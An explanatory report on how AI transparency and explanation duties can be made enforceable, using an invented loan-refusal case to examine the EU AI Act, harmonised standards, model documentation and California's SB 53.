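# Making AI transparency and explanation duties enforceable: documentation, review, audit and sanctions

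## What transparency, interpretability and explainability mean

Laws, technical standards and company codes demand that artificial intelligence (AI) systems be transparent, interpretable and explainable, especially systems that help decide who gets a loan, a job, an insurance policy or bail. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023), a set of case studies from the United States and the European Union, cites a 2019 survey in which 73 of 84 prominent AI strategy documents mentioned transparency or explainability. The terms alone leave much undefined. To enforce a duty to be "explainable", a regulator has to know what a company must produce, who should receive it, and how anyone could tell that it is missing or false.

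*Transparency* means that people outside the team that built a system can get information about its design, data, use and effects. *Interpretability* is how well a person can understand the way a system's model turns inputs into outputs. The model is the formula or network at the core of the system, which a computer has fitted to past data. *Explainability* is the ability to give a particular person a reason for the system's behaviour that they can use. *Auditability* means that an outsider has enough records and access to check claims about the system.

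Standards bodies do not all use the words this way. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards agency's risk framework, uses "transparency" for what happened in a system, "explainability" for how the system reached a decision, and "interpretability" for why, including what the output means to the user. This is roughly the reverse of the definitions above, since it puts the mechanism under "explainability" and the meaning under "interpretability". ISO/IEC (2025), the international standards bodies, use "explainability" for both ideas in their technical specification TS 6254, and note that some circles call the same thing interpretability. If a contract or statute leaves these words undefined, the vendor can pick whichever meaning is easiest to meet.

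### A loan refusal

In this invented example, a bank buys a loan-scoring model from a software vendor. Under the EU AI Act, the vendor is the *provider* because it develops the AI system and puts it on the market, and the bank is the *deployer* because it uses the system in its own work. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 100, and the bank lends to those who score 60 or more. One applicant, a graphic designer who left a salaried job fourteen months ago to work freelance, scores 57, so the bank refuses her a loan.

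Suppose the vendor has published the whole model, a neural network with several million numerical weights. The system is transparent because anyone can inspect it, but it is not interpretable, since nobody can tell from the weights why she scored 57. As ISO/IEC observe, a decision process stored as millions of parameters is not usually intelligible.

Now suppose that the vendor has published nothing, but the bank sends her a clear letter with two reasons: her recorded income is too low for the loan, and her credit-card balance is above half its limit. She could respond by paying down the card or asking for a smaller loan. The system is explainable to her without being transparent, and she cannot check that these are the real reasons. TS 6254 distinguishes a *rationale*, which identifies causes that affected the decision, from a *justification*, which is information sufficient to support the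 decision, whether or not it played any part in it. The bank's letter would read the same in either case, so fidelity, the match between an explanation and what the model actually does, needs its own tests.

The term "black box" blurs a similar distinction. TS 6254 distinguishes a *closed box*, from which outsiders can obtain only outputs, from an *opaque box*, whose workings are unintelligible even to someone who can see them. The published network is open but still opaque. A twelve-line points table that the vendor keeps as a trade secret is closed, but any clerk could follow it if the vendor published it.

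A system can be auditable even when the other properties are weak. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity of a system, including the processes behind its development and use, to be systematically and independently evaluated against set standards, whether or not the system is inherently transparent or explainable. An outside examiner can check a claim such as "we treat men and women with the same finances alike" on a secret network that nobody understands, if the bank logs every input and score, records which version of the model was running, and lets the examiner rerun old cases. The fully published network could fail the same audit if the bank had kept no record of the version that scored her. Verma and colleagues also stress that the properties help one another. An examiner who cannot interpret a model has fewer ways to find out what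 is wrong with it.

### Why the model is only part of the answer

The designer's letter mentions low recorded income. In fact she earns more than she did in her old job. The bank counts freelance income only after two full years of tax returns, so the clerk who took her application entered zero, and the model scored her as having no earnings. The bank's risk committee had set the pass mark at 60. She would have passed a year earlier, when it was 55. She complains to the appeals desk, which may correct factual errors but not question policy, and it confirms the refusal.

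Writers in the field call such a system *sociotechnical* because its outcome results from technology, people and rules together, in this case a model, a threshold, a clerk, a policy and an appeals desk. An accurate account of the model alone (low income did lower the score) could still leave out the reason for the refusal. NIST trecontains all the characteristics of trustworthy AI as sociotechnical for this kind of reason, and extends transparency to who made decisions during deployment and how.

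A Dutch scandal shows how much can depend on the people who use a model. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) reports that the tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help assess childcare benefits, and that it disproportionately flagged citizens with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and thousands of children went into foster care. People who challenged the decisions were told that officials could not access the algorithm's inputs, and some officials reportedly defended a decision by citing the algorithm's output. Publishing the code would have helped researchers, but it would not have given families an official who could look at their file and reverse the decision.

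### Five audiences

Different people need different information about the same refusal.

| Audience | What this audience needs to know |
|---|---|
| Applicant | Which facts about her counted, whether the bank recorded them correctly, what she could change, and who can reconsider the decision |
| Bank staff | What the score measures, how often and for whom it goes wrong, when to distrust it, and whether they may overrule it |
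| Auditor | Which model version, data, threshold and policy produced the decision, with enough records and access to check the bank's and the vendor's claims |
| Regulator | Whether refusals across all applicants comply with the law, and whether the bank or the vendor answers for a fault |
| Public | That the bank scores applicants by machine, what effects this has on which groups, and who supervises it |

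One document will not serve every audience. In ISO/IEC's example of a loan application, a developer wants an explanation of the system's inner workings, while the applicant is better off with one based on aspects of her case that she can understand and control. Her explanation may even favour comprehension over faithfulness to the inner workings. That is reasonable in a letter to her, but dangerous if the bank later gives the same letter to an auditor as evidence. The applicant also needs to know who is accountable at each stage and whom to contact for a human review, which no analysis of the model can tell her. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, calls this a "responsibility explanation" and lists it among the kinds an organisation should give.

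The bank needs information about the model as well as supplying it to others. It did not build the model, and its staff know only what the vendor chose to tell them. ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) includes among the purposes of transparency helping customers judge whether a system suits their situation and helping auditors assess conformity with requirements. If the bank never asked how the model treats short freelance histories, it cannot explain this to its regulator or to the designer.

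### How policy has used the two ideas

Legislators and regulators have used transparency and explainability for at least five purposes. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* gives an example of each, based on the law as of 2023.

The narrowest requirement is for a specific kind of explanation. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its rules, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons, and these must describe the factors it actually considered. Congress wanted to educate consumers and deter discrimination, on the theory that lenders who must explain themselves will behave better. An officer at one lender said the rule forces developers to ask whether they would be comfortable telling the world what they rely on. Some analysts think the notices lenders send are rarely actionable.

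A regulator can instead ask for transparency in non-binding guidance on how firms govern themselves. In its 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve asks banks to document design choices, data and assumptions, and to provide for "effective challenge" by independent critics inside the bank who have the skill to find faults and enough influence to get them fixed. Explanation techniques fit this approach well because the Federal Reserve expects banks to weigh several imperfect tests together rather than rely on any one.

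Colorado's 2021 law on unfair discrimination in insurance is an example of a third use, binding governance rules in a closely regulated industry. Insurers must explain to the state's Division of Insurance how they use outside consumer data in their models. The Division supervises hundreds of insurers with a small staff and probably can't judge technical explanations, so its early work on detailed rules focused on testing outcomes for racial disparities and on internal oversight. The law keeps insurers' filings confidential, so outsiders depend on the Division to notice problems.

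Transparency can also help people who sue. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would let courts order companies to disclose documentation or logs to a claimant with a plausible case. In certain cases, a court could also presume that a company's proven fault caused the harm, leaving the company to disprove the link. An explanation too uncertain to prove causation might then still help the claimant.

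In its broadest use, "transparency" means open disclosure. A 2019 Idaho law requires that all documents, data and records used to build pretrial risk assessment tools, which estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, be open to public inspection, auditing and testing. Developers may not withhold this material as a trade secret. The original bill also prohibited tools that were not "free from bias". It only narrowly passed out of committee, where witnesses asked who would decide what counted as bias and who would pay for the assessment. After the sponsors dropped the prohibition, the bill passed almost unanimously.

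Legislators who disagree about whether a problem exists can still agree to let people look for it, but the state then leaves that work to researchers, defence lawyers and campaign groups. Precise explanation duties keep more of the work with the company. In the case studies, however, existing explanation techniques were often too complex for overstretched regulators to evaluate, too uncertain for a pass-or-fail test, and limited to a small part of the system.

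### From looking in to being told

The five uses differ in who controls the information. In Idaho, outsiders may inspect it themselves, while a refused borrower receives an account written by the lender. Busuioc and colleagues argue that debate about AI has moved from visibility, the older meaning of transparency, to communication, in which the organisation under scrutiny chooses what to reveal and how to describe it. They cite the European Central Bank as a precedent. Under pressure to be more open, the bank resisted giving access to raw information and redefined transparency as structuring information so that the public could understand it. With AI, a developer can keep the model secret and offer a second, simpler model that approximates its behaviour. People who rely on that explanation then depend on the honesty of a developer with a large stake in what it says. Busuioc and colleagues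 found the same weakness in the draft EU AI Act, under which a provider could satisfy its duties to users with instructions and output statistics while disclosing little about how the system works.

The wording of international standards has changed in the same direction. A 2022 ISO/IEC standard defined transparency as appropriate information being "made available" to stakeholders, and ISO/IEC TS 6254 replaced this with "communicated". The new word is more demanding in one respect, because a vendor that posts ten thousand pages online has made information available but may have communicated nothing. A letter likewise helps the designer more than a repository of code would. The risk is that the letter replaces the access that someone else would need to check it.

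Companies reply that access would let applicants game the score. Busuioc and colleagues, citing the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, answer that gaming a well-designed credit score means doing what the lender wants, such as paying off an overdraft. If people can cheat a score without becoming better borrowers, it probably relies on poor proxies.

### Does seeing help?

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, make the best-known case against relying on transparency at all. Most calls for openness, they argue, assume that observation gives insight and that insight gives the knowledge needed to govern. They list ten ways this reasoning fails. Some concern understanding, as when Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas and engineers with total access to the system could not say precisely where the fault lay. Even a full release of code and data captures a changing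 system at only one moment. Other objections concern power. Disclosure leaves individuals to find and interpret the information, and it shames only organisations that are vulnerable to shame; data brokers have survived a good deal of exposure. If wrongdoing continues after everyone knows about it, the public may just become more cynical. Ananny and Crawford propose examining the relations between people, rules and code across a system, because looking inside any one component misses these relations. The designer's case supports their argument, since the two-year income rule appears nowhere in the weights.

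Defenders of transparency accept much of this but dispute the conclusion drawn from it. Busuioc and colleagues argue that transparency was only ever meant to make hidden things visible. If nobody acts on a disclosure, they fault the bodies that should have acted and want those bodies strengthened. Few applicants will read source code, but journalists, regulators and scholars can read it for them and raise the alarm. When code has been kept secret, such people have had to reconstruct models by guesswork. *Transparent to whom?* (2018) starts from the sceptics' own premise that algorithms are sociotechnical and reaches a compatible conclusion, that nobody can hold algorithms to account without a critical audience.

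About three and a half years after Idaho's law passed, *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* reported only one successful records request citing the law, made by a national group, and no sustained effort on these tools by the Idaho organisations consulted. This fits the view that disclosure achieves little without an audience. It is weak evidence, though, because it was never clear that any Idaho county used an opaque commercial tool.

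The defenders' reply seems right about power and about the burden on individuals, since a competent and well-funded institution can ease both problems. It answers the technical objection less well. Where the engineers themselves cannot trace a fault through the weights, a regulator is unlikely to do better, and will have to test what the system does to people, as Colorado's Division of Insurance set out to do. In either case, publication is only one part of accountability, which Metcalf and colleagues, whose framework the case studies adopt, describe as someone who provides information, a forum that evaluates it, and consequences that follow. For the loan model, that means a supervisor with staff able to examine the vendor's records and the legal power to make the bank change its threshold, its income rule or its vendor.

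## Writing a duty that can be tested

A supervisor can make the bank change its threshold or vendor only if someone has broken a rule, but legislators write many transparency rules so loosely that nobody could break them.

A duty that can be tested has to specify seven things: who owes it, to whom, what they must show, when, to what standard, with what proof, and with what consequence. These can be in different articles, but an inspector has to be able to find each one. Suppose a law says only that "credit models must be explainable". The vendor and the bank can each claim that the other owes the explanation. If the bank owes it, the bank can send a technical memo to the regulator and nothing to the applicant. It can describe credit scoring in general instead of why the designer scored 57, and it can do so eight months after refusing her. It can call two vague sentences an explanation, because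 the law sets no standard, and nobody can contradict it without records that the law doesn't require it to keep. Even if an inspector finds that the bank broke the law, the law specifies no consequence.

### Article 13 of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan among the high-risk uses, so the vendor's model counts as high-risk under the Act. Article 13 contains the transparency duty for such systems. The consolidated text on the Commission's *Article 13* page requires them to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The system must come with instructions for use, and the article lists what they must contain, from the provider's contact details to the hardware the system needs.

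| Part of the duty | What Article 13 settles | What it leaves open for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | The provider, by way of Article 16 | Little |
| To whom | Deployers, here the bank | Whether the reader is the bank's data scientist or the clerk who takes applications |
| What they must show | A list of contents for the instructions | Whether the items on explanation, groups and data apply at all |
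| When | On delivery, since the instructions come with the system | How soon the vendor must revise them after an update |
| To what standard | "Sufficiently" transparent; information that is concise, complete, correct and clear | How much understanding is enough |
| With what proof | Nothing here; the Act requires technical documentation and a conformity assessment elsewhere | Whether the vendor must ever try the instructions on a bank employee |
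| With what consequence | Nothing here; fines stand in another chapter | How bad a shortfall has to be to earn one |

The list of contents weakens where an explanation would matter most, although it looks like the firmest part of the duty. It has seven items on the system's characteristics and limits. The provider must always state three of them: the intended purpose, the tested accuracy, and the known circumstances that may create risks. The other four are qualified by "where applicable" or "when appropriate": the system's ability to explain its output, its performance for particular groups, the data behind it, and the information that helps a deployer interpret a result. A vendor could decide that separate figures for freelancers are not appropriate, leave them out, and argue that it has complied.

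An inspector can test whether instructions are "complete" and "correct" by looking for a missing item or a misstated error rate. "Sufficiently transparent" is harder to test because it depends on what a bank employee understands after reading the instructions, and Article 13 does not require anyone to check that.

The article also has two aims. Its first sentence concerns *transparency for users*, meaning that the clerk should understand what a 57 means and when to doubt it. Its second sentence concerns *transparency for compliance*, because it ties the type and degree of transparency to whether the provider and the deployer can meet their other obligations under the Act. Checking the first aim requires having a clerk work through a stack of applications with the instructions, while an official can check the second by comparing a file with a list. The second check takes much less work, so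 a vendor under deadline will tend to write documentation to satisfy it, and the bank may end up with eighty pages that meet every item on the list but that no clerk has opened.

Vagueness like Article 13's is common in policies on AI explanation. In *Explainability in AI Policies*, Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) surveyed policy papers, laws and standards from the EU, the US and the UK, sorted them by theme, and compared them with research on explanation. They found that policies often relied on coarse notions of explanation. They suggested that officials saw explanation mainly as a tool for managing risk, and that there was no agreement on what makes an explanation valid or how feasible it is to produce. Their recommendations covered definitions, feasibility, usability, and who should answer for an explanation. The survey predates the final AI Act, but the table above suggests that the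 Act deals better with who should answer for an explanation than with definitions.

### Five requirements for the loan model

A regulator's rule for credit scoring, or a contract between the bank and the vendor, could turn Article 13 into something like this. The figures are invented.

1. Ten working days before the bank starts to use any version of the model, the vendor gives the bank's head of lending instructions that name the version and list every change since the last one.
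2. For each ten-point band of scores, the instructions state what share of past borrowers defaulted, with separate figures for employees and freelancers. The bank repeats the calculation on 20,000 of its own past loans, and its shares come within three percentage points of the vendor's.
3. With every score below 60, the system shows the clerk the three recorded facts that lowered the score most, and the value it used for each.
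4. Before launch, twenty clerks who have read only the instructions each work through thirty old applications. Ten of these contain a planted error, such as a monthly income entered as a yearly one. On average the clerks find at least eight of the ten.
5. The vendor and the bank keep the results of these tests and give them to the supervisor within ten working days of a request. If a result is missing or falls short, the bank may not use that version to refuse anyone.

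An inspector could check every line in a few days. The second requirement also removes the vendor's discretion over freelancers. The fourth measures understanding directly, which Article 13 does not require.

The bank would still refuse the designer, because her income of zero came from its two-year rule and not from a mistake. All five requirements concern the vendor's model and the people who read its output, so they don't cover the bank's own policy. She would need a second duty, owed by the bank. Precise rules tend to miss cases their writers did not think of. A vendor could also meet them without explaining the model any better, for example by filling its instructions with tips on spotting the ten most common data-entry errors in order to pass the clerk exercise. For both reasons, it seems wise to keep a general duty as a backstop to the specific ones.

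Someone also has to choose the numbers. Setting the figure at eight errors out of ten means deciding how many mistakes the public should tolerate, and the EU has had to settle who makes such choices.

### Detail in the statute

Legislators could write such requirements into the law. Anyone could then read the rule for free, elected representatives would be accountable for it, and every company would have to follow the same text. A law can be this detailed when it covers one kind of product, as the US rules on credit refusals do. The AI Act covers loans, but also exam scoring and robot-assisted surgery, where an exercise with twenty clerks makes no sense.

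Legislators are also slow to correct their own wording. The Act's definition of "safety component", which decides whether many systems count as high-risk, proved too unclear for providers to apply. The European Parliament and Council corrected it through another law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, two years after the Act entered into force.

That law also loosened a duty that was already hard to test. The original Act told companies to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff. After complaints about the burden, which falls hardest on smaller firms, companies now have to take measures to support literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. An inspector could have argued about what "sufficient" meant under the original wording, whereas almost any training course would probably satisfy the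 new one.

### Case-by-case judgement

Legislators can instead leave the wording open and let regulators and courts decide what it requires in each case. A judge with the designer's file would see that her score rested on an income of zero, and could find the explanation inadequate even though nobody writing the rule had foreseen the problem. Open wording also gives vendors no fixed test to tailor their explanations to.

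The drawback is that a company may learn what the law required only after breaking it. Unlike a large bank, a vendor with nine employees cannot pay lawyers to predict the answer, so it may spend too much on precautions or leave the market. Authorities in 27 countries may also reach different answers, a risk the European Parliament and Council acknowledge in the Omnibus. Guidance helps with both problems. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* give authorities and companies practical advice on Article 50 of the Act, whose duties include marking AI-generated content. But guidance and judgement both depend on competent officials, and several member states were late in setting up their authorities.

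### How an EU harmonised standard works

Technical standards are meant to provide detail faster than legislation can. Since 1985 the EU has generally confined its product laws to "essential requirements" and left the details to standards. The European Commission described the procedure in 2026 in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission first requests a standard from recognised standards bodies, which for AI are CEN and CENELEC, two private European organisations. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. National members comment on each draft at a stage called the enquiry and then normally vote on the final text. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The European Parliament or a member state can still object after the citation, and the Commission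 can then restrict or withdraw it.

Once the European Commission has cited a standard, a provider that follows it has a *presumption of conformity* with the legal requirements that the standard covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, public authorities then have the burden of disproving conformity. An annex to each cited standard shows which parts of the law the standard's clauses correspond to. Providers may ignore a standard, but then they have to show in some other way that they comply with the law.

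The committee that writes a cited standard on transparency settles much of what "sufficiently transparent" means. If the standard included the clerk exercise, a vendor that ran it and passed would be protected unless a regulator could prove that the instructions were useless anyway. If the standard required only a document with the right headings, the vendor would get the same protection for far less work, and the bank's clerks would be no better informed.

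Small firms have the most to gain from a ready-made method, since a nine-person vendor can follow a checklist more cheaply than it can hire a lawyer to interpret vague wording. The Omnibus uses this argument to call for further standards that would spare companies duplicate testing and paperwork. It also extends a simplified form of quality management, which the Act had reserved for the smallest companies, to all small and medium-sized ones. But small firms can least afford to send someone to standards committee meetings. The EU pays for some participation. One fellowship programme has given over €7 million to more than 900 standards experts, or roughly €8,000 each.

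### Political choices in private committees

A standard on accuracy or bias can easily settle a political question, such as how many creditworthy freelancers a bank may wrongly refuse, incidentally to technical ones such as which formula to use for an error rate. Euronews (2025) reported this objection from Bram Vranken of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, who called it deeply problematic to delegate public policymaking on AI to a private body. He said the EU was using standards for the first time to implement requirements on fundamental rights, fairness and bias.

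His group complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work and that outsiders cannot learn whom the experts work for. It wanted the committee to publish its minutes and its members' affiliations, and consultants to name their clients. The European Commission had answered in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is part of the standards bodies' code of conduct, and that participants are reminded of the code at the start of each meeting. When the group later asked for the affiliations, the Commission replied that it held no documents showing them.

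Access to the finished standards is better. In March 2024, the European Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, after the Commission had refused them to two non-profit organisations on copyright grounds (Euronews, 2024). The judges took no position on disclosing minutes and lists of participants. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission on this gap because harmonised standards form part of EU law and can affect fundamental rights.

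The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration. In her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of a standard before approving it. She also suggested ways the Commission could encourage these bodies to open their procedures.

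Much depends on that review. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials went through all the drafts. But the European Commission says it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that follows the proper procedure and matches the law. The review would be a strong check if the law were precise, but under Article 13 the reviewers can compare a draft only with words like "sufficiently" and "appropriate", so a weak standard might well pass. The European Ombudsman asked whether the Commission would replace deficient standards with "common specifications" of its own, which would at least leave the choice to a public body.

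The objection seems right about thresholds but wrong about most of the rest. Experts know better than members of parliament how to sample old loans or run a comprehension test. A sensible statute would specify who must understand what and what level of failure is unacceptable, and leave the methods of measurement to standards. Regulators and courts would deal with cases not covered by either, such as the designer's.

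### Where the standards stand in late 2026

Vendors cannot currently rely on a harmonised standard for Article 13. In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards by April 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

To speed up the development of standards, CEN and CENELEC adopted a measure that their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional and temporary. A draft that gets a positive result at the enquiry can skip the formal vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next edition. This saves time, but if someone points out during the enquiry that a transparency test is too easy, vendors may already be relying on the test when the committee takes up the point.

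CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard in July 2026. It covers quality management, meaning the policies and procedures a provider uses to keep its work in order. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, gives 14 October as the date the text enters into force as a harmonised standard. The rest were still in development that month. The table combines these dates with the list in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal.

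| Document | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management for the AI Act | In force as a harmonised standard since 14 October |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft |
| ISO/IEC 12792:2025 | Taxonomy of transparency | Published; no presumption of conformity |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 | Explainability and interpretability | Published; no presumption of conformity |
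| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | AI management systems | Published; no presumption of conformity |
| ISO/IEC 42006:2025 | Bodies that audit and certify AI management systems | Published; no presumption of conformity |

The draft to watch for Article 13 is prEN 18229-2. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations that put AI systems on the market, in any sector. Because the draft is meant for surgery and exams as well as credit, it is unlikely to specify error rates for freelancers, so somebody will still have to adapt it to loans. Its companion drafts have reached public comment. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on logging, went to members for enquiry in May, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft on human oversight, is dated September. Explainability has no dedicated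 entry among the ten subjects on which the Commission requested standards or in Luxembourg's list of major European drafts.

The international standards are further along, but a vendor should be careful what it claims for them. The Commission prefers to build on international work where it can, but it ordered a new text on quality management because the aims and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the Act's. For the bank, a certificate under that standard is evidence that the vendor has a system for managing its AI work, not that a clerk can interpret a score.

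### The timetable after the Omnibus

The late standards have delayed the law. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, first to stand-alone systems such as those used for credit scoring. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council said they were moving that date because standards and guidance were missing and national authorities had been set up late, which would have made companies' costs much higher. The rules will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, and to systems embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

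Other parts of the Act kept their dates. The Commission and national authorities began enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The transparency duties in Article 50 took effect that day, although providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. Enforcement also began in August against providers of general-purpose models, whose duties had applied for a year without the threat of fines. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for these models. It points providers to a voluntary code of practice, but following it does not create a presumption of conformity.

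The loan vendor may remain exempt even after the new dates. Under the Omnibus, a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply may go on selling the same type and model without meeting them, until it significantly changes the design. The explanatory text does not specify whether retraining the model on newer loans counts as a significant change, and a vendor has good reason to argue that it does not. A bank that buys the model in 2029 could therefore receive a system to which Article 13 has never applied. If the bank wants the five requirements met while the exemption lasts, it has to put them in the purchase contract, so that a vendor that fails to meet them loses the sale.

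## Documenting a model or system

A contract can require the vendor to hand over instructions and test results, but the vendor can supply only what its developers wrote down while building the model. If an engineer drops four thousand records from the training data in 2026 without noting it, nobody will be able to explain in 2029 why the model treats the people in those records differently.

### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

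Researchers proposed the basic formats before any law required them. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues observed that electronic components come with a datasheet listing their operating characteristics, while people who trained models shared datasets without one. They drew up questions for a dataset's creators about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is unsuitable for, and who maintains it.

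One of those answers could have helped the designer. Suppose the vendor trained its model on old applications from several banks, some of which had the same two-year rule for freelancers. In those records, an income of zero sometimes means "no earnings" and sometimes "earnings we did not count". A vendor required to describe how the banks prepared their data would probably have noticed this, and a bank that read the description could have asked about it before buying.

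Margaret Mitchell and colleagues did the same for trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card is a page or two on what a model is for, how its developers tested it, and how well it performs for different groups of people. One sample card described a model that detects smiles in photographs. Its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, a difference that a single accuracy figure would have hidden.

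A system card covers a model and the system around it, including filters and other safeguards. Developers of large general-purpose models now use the term for long public reports on abilities, tests and risks. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 is 120 pages long. The extra length lets readers verify more only if they can check the individual entries.

### One claim, written two ways

Suppose the loan vendor's file says "tested for fairness". That claim is true if anyone ran any fairness test, even one the model failed. Here is an invented entry on the same subject that an inspector could use.

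| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | 3.2 |
| Date of test | 9 March 2026 |
| Dataset | 12,000 loans that three client banks made in 2021 and that have since ended; none used in training |
| Metric | Among borrowers who repaid in full, the share whom the model scores below 60 |
| Result by group | Employees: 768 of 9,600 (8%). Freelancers: 247 of 1,300 (19%) |
| Threshold, set before the test | A gap of no more than 5 percentage points |
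| Outcome | Failed, with a gap of 11 points; released with a warning to client banks |
| Responsible person | The vendor's head of testing, by name |
| Known limit | Covers only people who received a loan |

The inspector can ask for version 3.2 and the 12,000 records, run the model on them, and count the freelancers who score below the pass mark. If she finds 400 instead of 247, the entry is false and she knows whom to question. The bank also learns that, at its current pass mark, the model would turn away almost one in five freelancers who would have repaid.

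The last row is easy to leave out. Freelancers whom the banks refused in 2021 have no repayment record, so the test cannot show how the model treats people like them. The true gap could be larger or smaller than 11 points.

### The file for a high-risk system

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before selling the system, and to keep it up to date. Under Annex IV, the documentation must at least describe the system's purpose and version, its general logic, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, and what the system is meant to optimise. It must also describe where the training data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it, in what the annex calls "datasheets", the researchers' term. The other required contents are risk management, human oversight, later changes and the plan for monitoring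 the system in use.

Annex IV's testing requirements are close to the loan entry above. The provider must document the test data, the metrics and any potentially discriminatory effects, and include test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". Annex IV does not prescribe a metric or a pass mark. The provider chooses the metrics and explains why they suit the system, so the vendor could leave freelancers out as easily as under Article 13.

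The provider must keep the file for ten years after the system goes on the market. Article 11 gives the bank no right to the file, and the bank receives only the shorter instructions for use. The duty, like the other high-risk rules, does not apply to systems such as the loan model until December 2027.

### Three documents for a general-purpose model

Now suppose the vendor adds a general-purpose language model, bought from a large developer, to read applicants' bank statements and sort their income by type. The vendor then depends on the developer's documentation. Article 53 of the Act already requires the developer to produce separate documents for three kinds of reader.

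The developer keeps technical documentation for national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It covers the design, the training process, the evaluation results, the computing power used and the energy consumed. The developer gives a narrower set of information to businesses that build on the model. The voluntary code of practice combines both in a single Model Documentation Form, which marks whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream businesses. The developer gives businesses their items without being asked, but the AI Office and national authorities have to request theirs.

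Under the Act, the package for businesses should give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, but the minimum list in Annex XII doesn't include test results. It covers acceptable uses, the licence, input formats and the type and origin of the training data. A developer could supply every item without revealing how often the model mistakes a one-off payment for a salary, so the loan vendor would have to measure this itself or negotiate for the figure.

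The third document is a public summary of the content used for training, meant mainly to help authors, publishers and other rightsholders find out whether a developer used their work. Under the Commission's July 2025 template, the developer lists the main public datasets, describes its web crawling, and names the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies name the top 5% or 1,000 domains. The list will probably include a newspaper with a popular website but not a local historian with forty pages online, even if the developer copied every page.

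Open-source developers don't have to provide the first two documents unless their model poses systemic risk, but they must still provide the public summary. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

California also requires developers of generative AI systems to post documentation on their training data, according to the legislative summary that CalMatters hosts. This law is separate from the one on frontier models discussed below. xAI asked a federal court to block it and lost. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state is defending the ruling on appeal by arguing that informing the public is an important governmental interest. If xAI wins the appeal, other compulsory disclosures could face similar challenges.

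### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to two tiers of company, neither of which includes the loan vendor. A *frontier developer* has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

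Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the company's website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the model's intended uses and any restrictions on use. The report doesn't have to include test results if the developer is below the revenue threshold, so such a developer can comply without publishing evidence of how its model behaves.

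Large developers must also include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law specifies, such as a cyberattack without human oversight. A developer can comply by putting all this in a system card, a format that developers had used voluntarily before the law.

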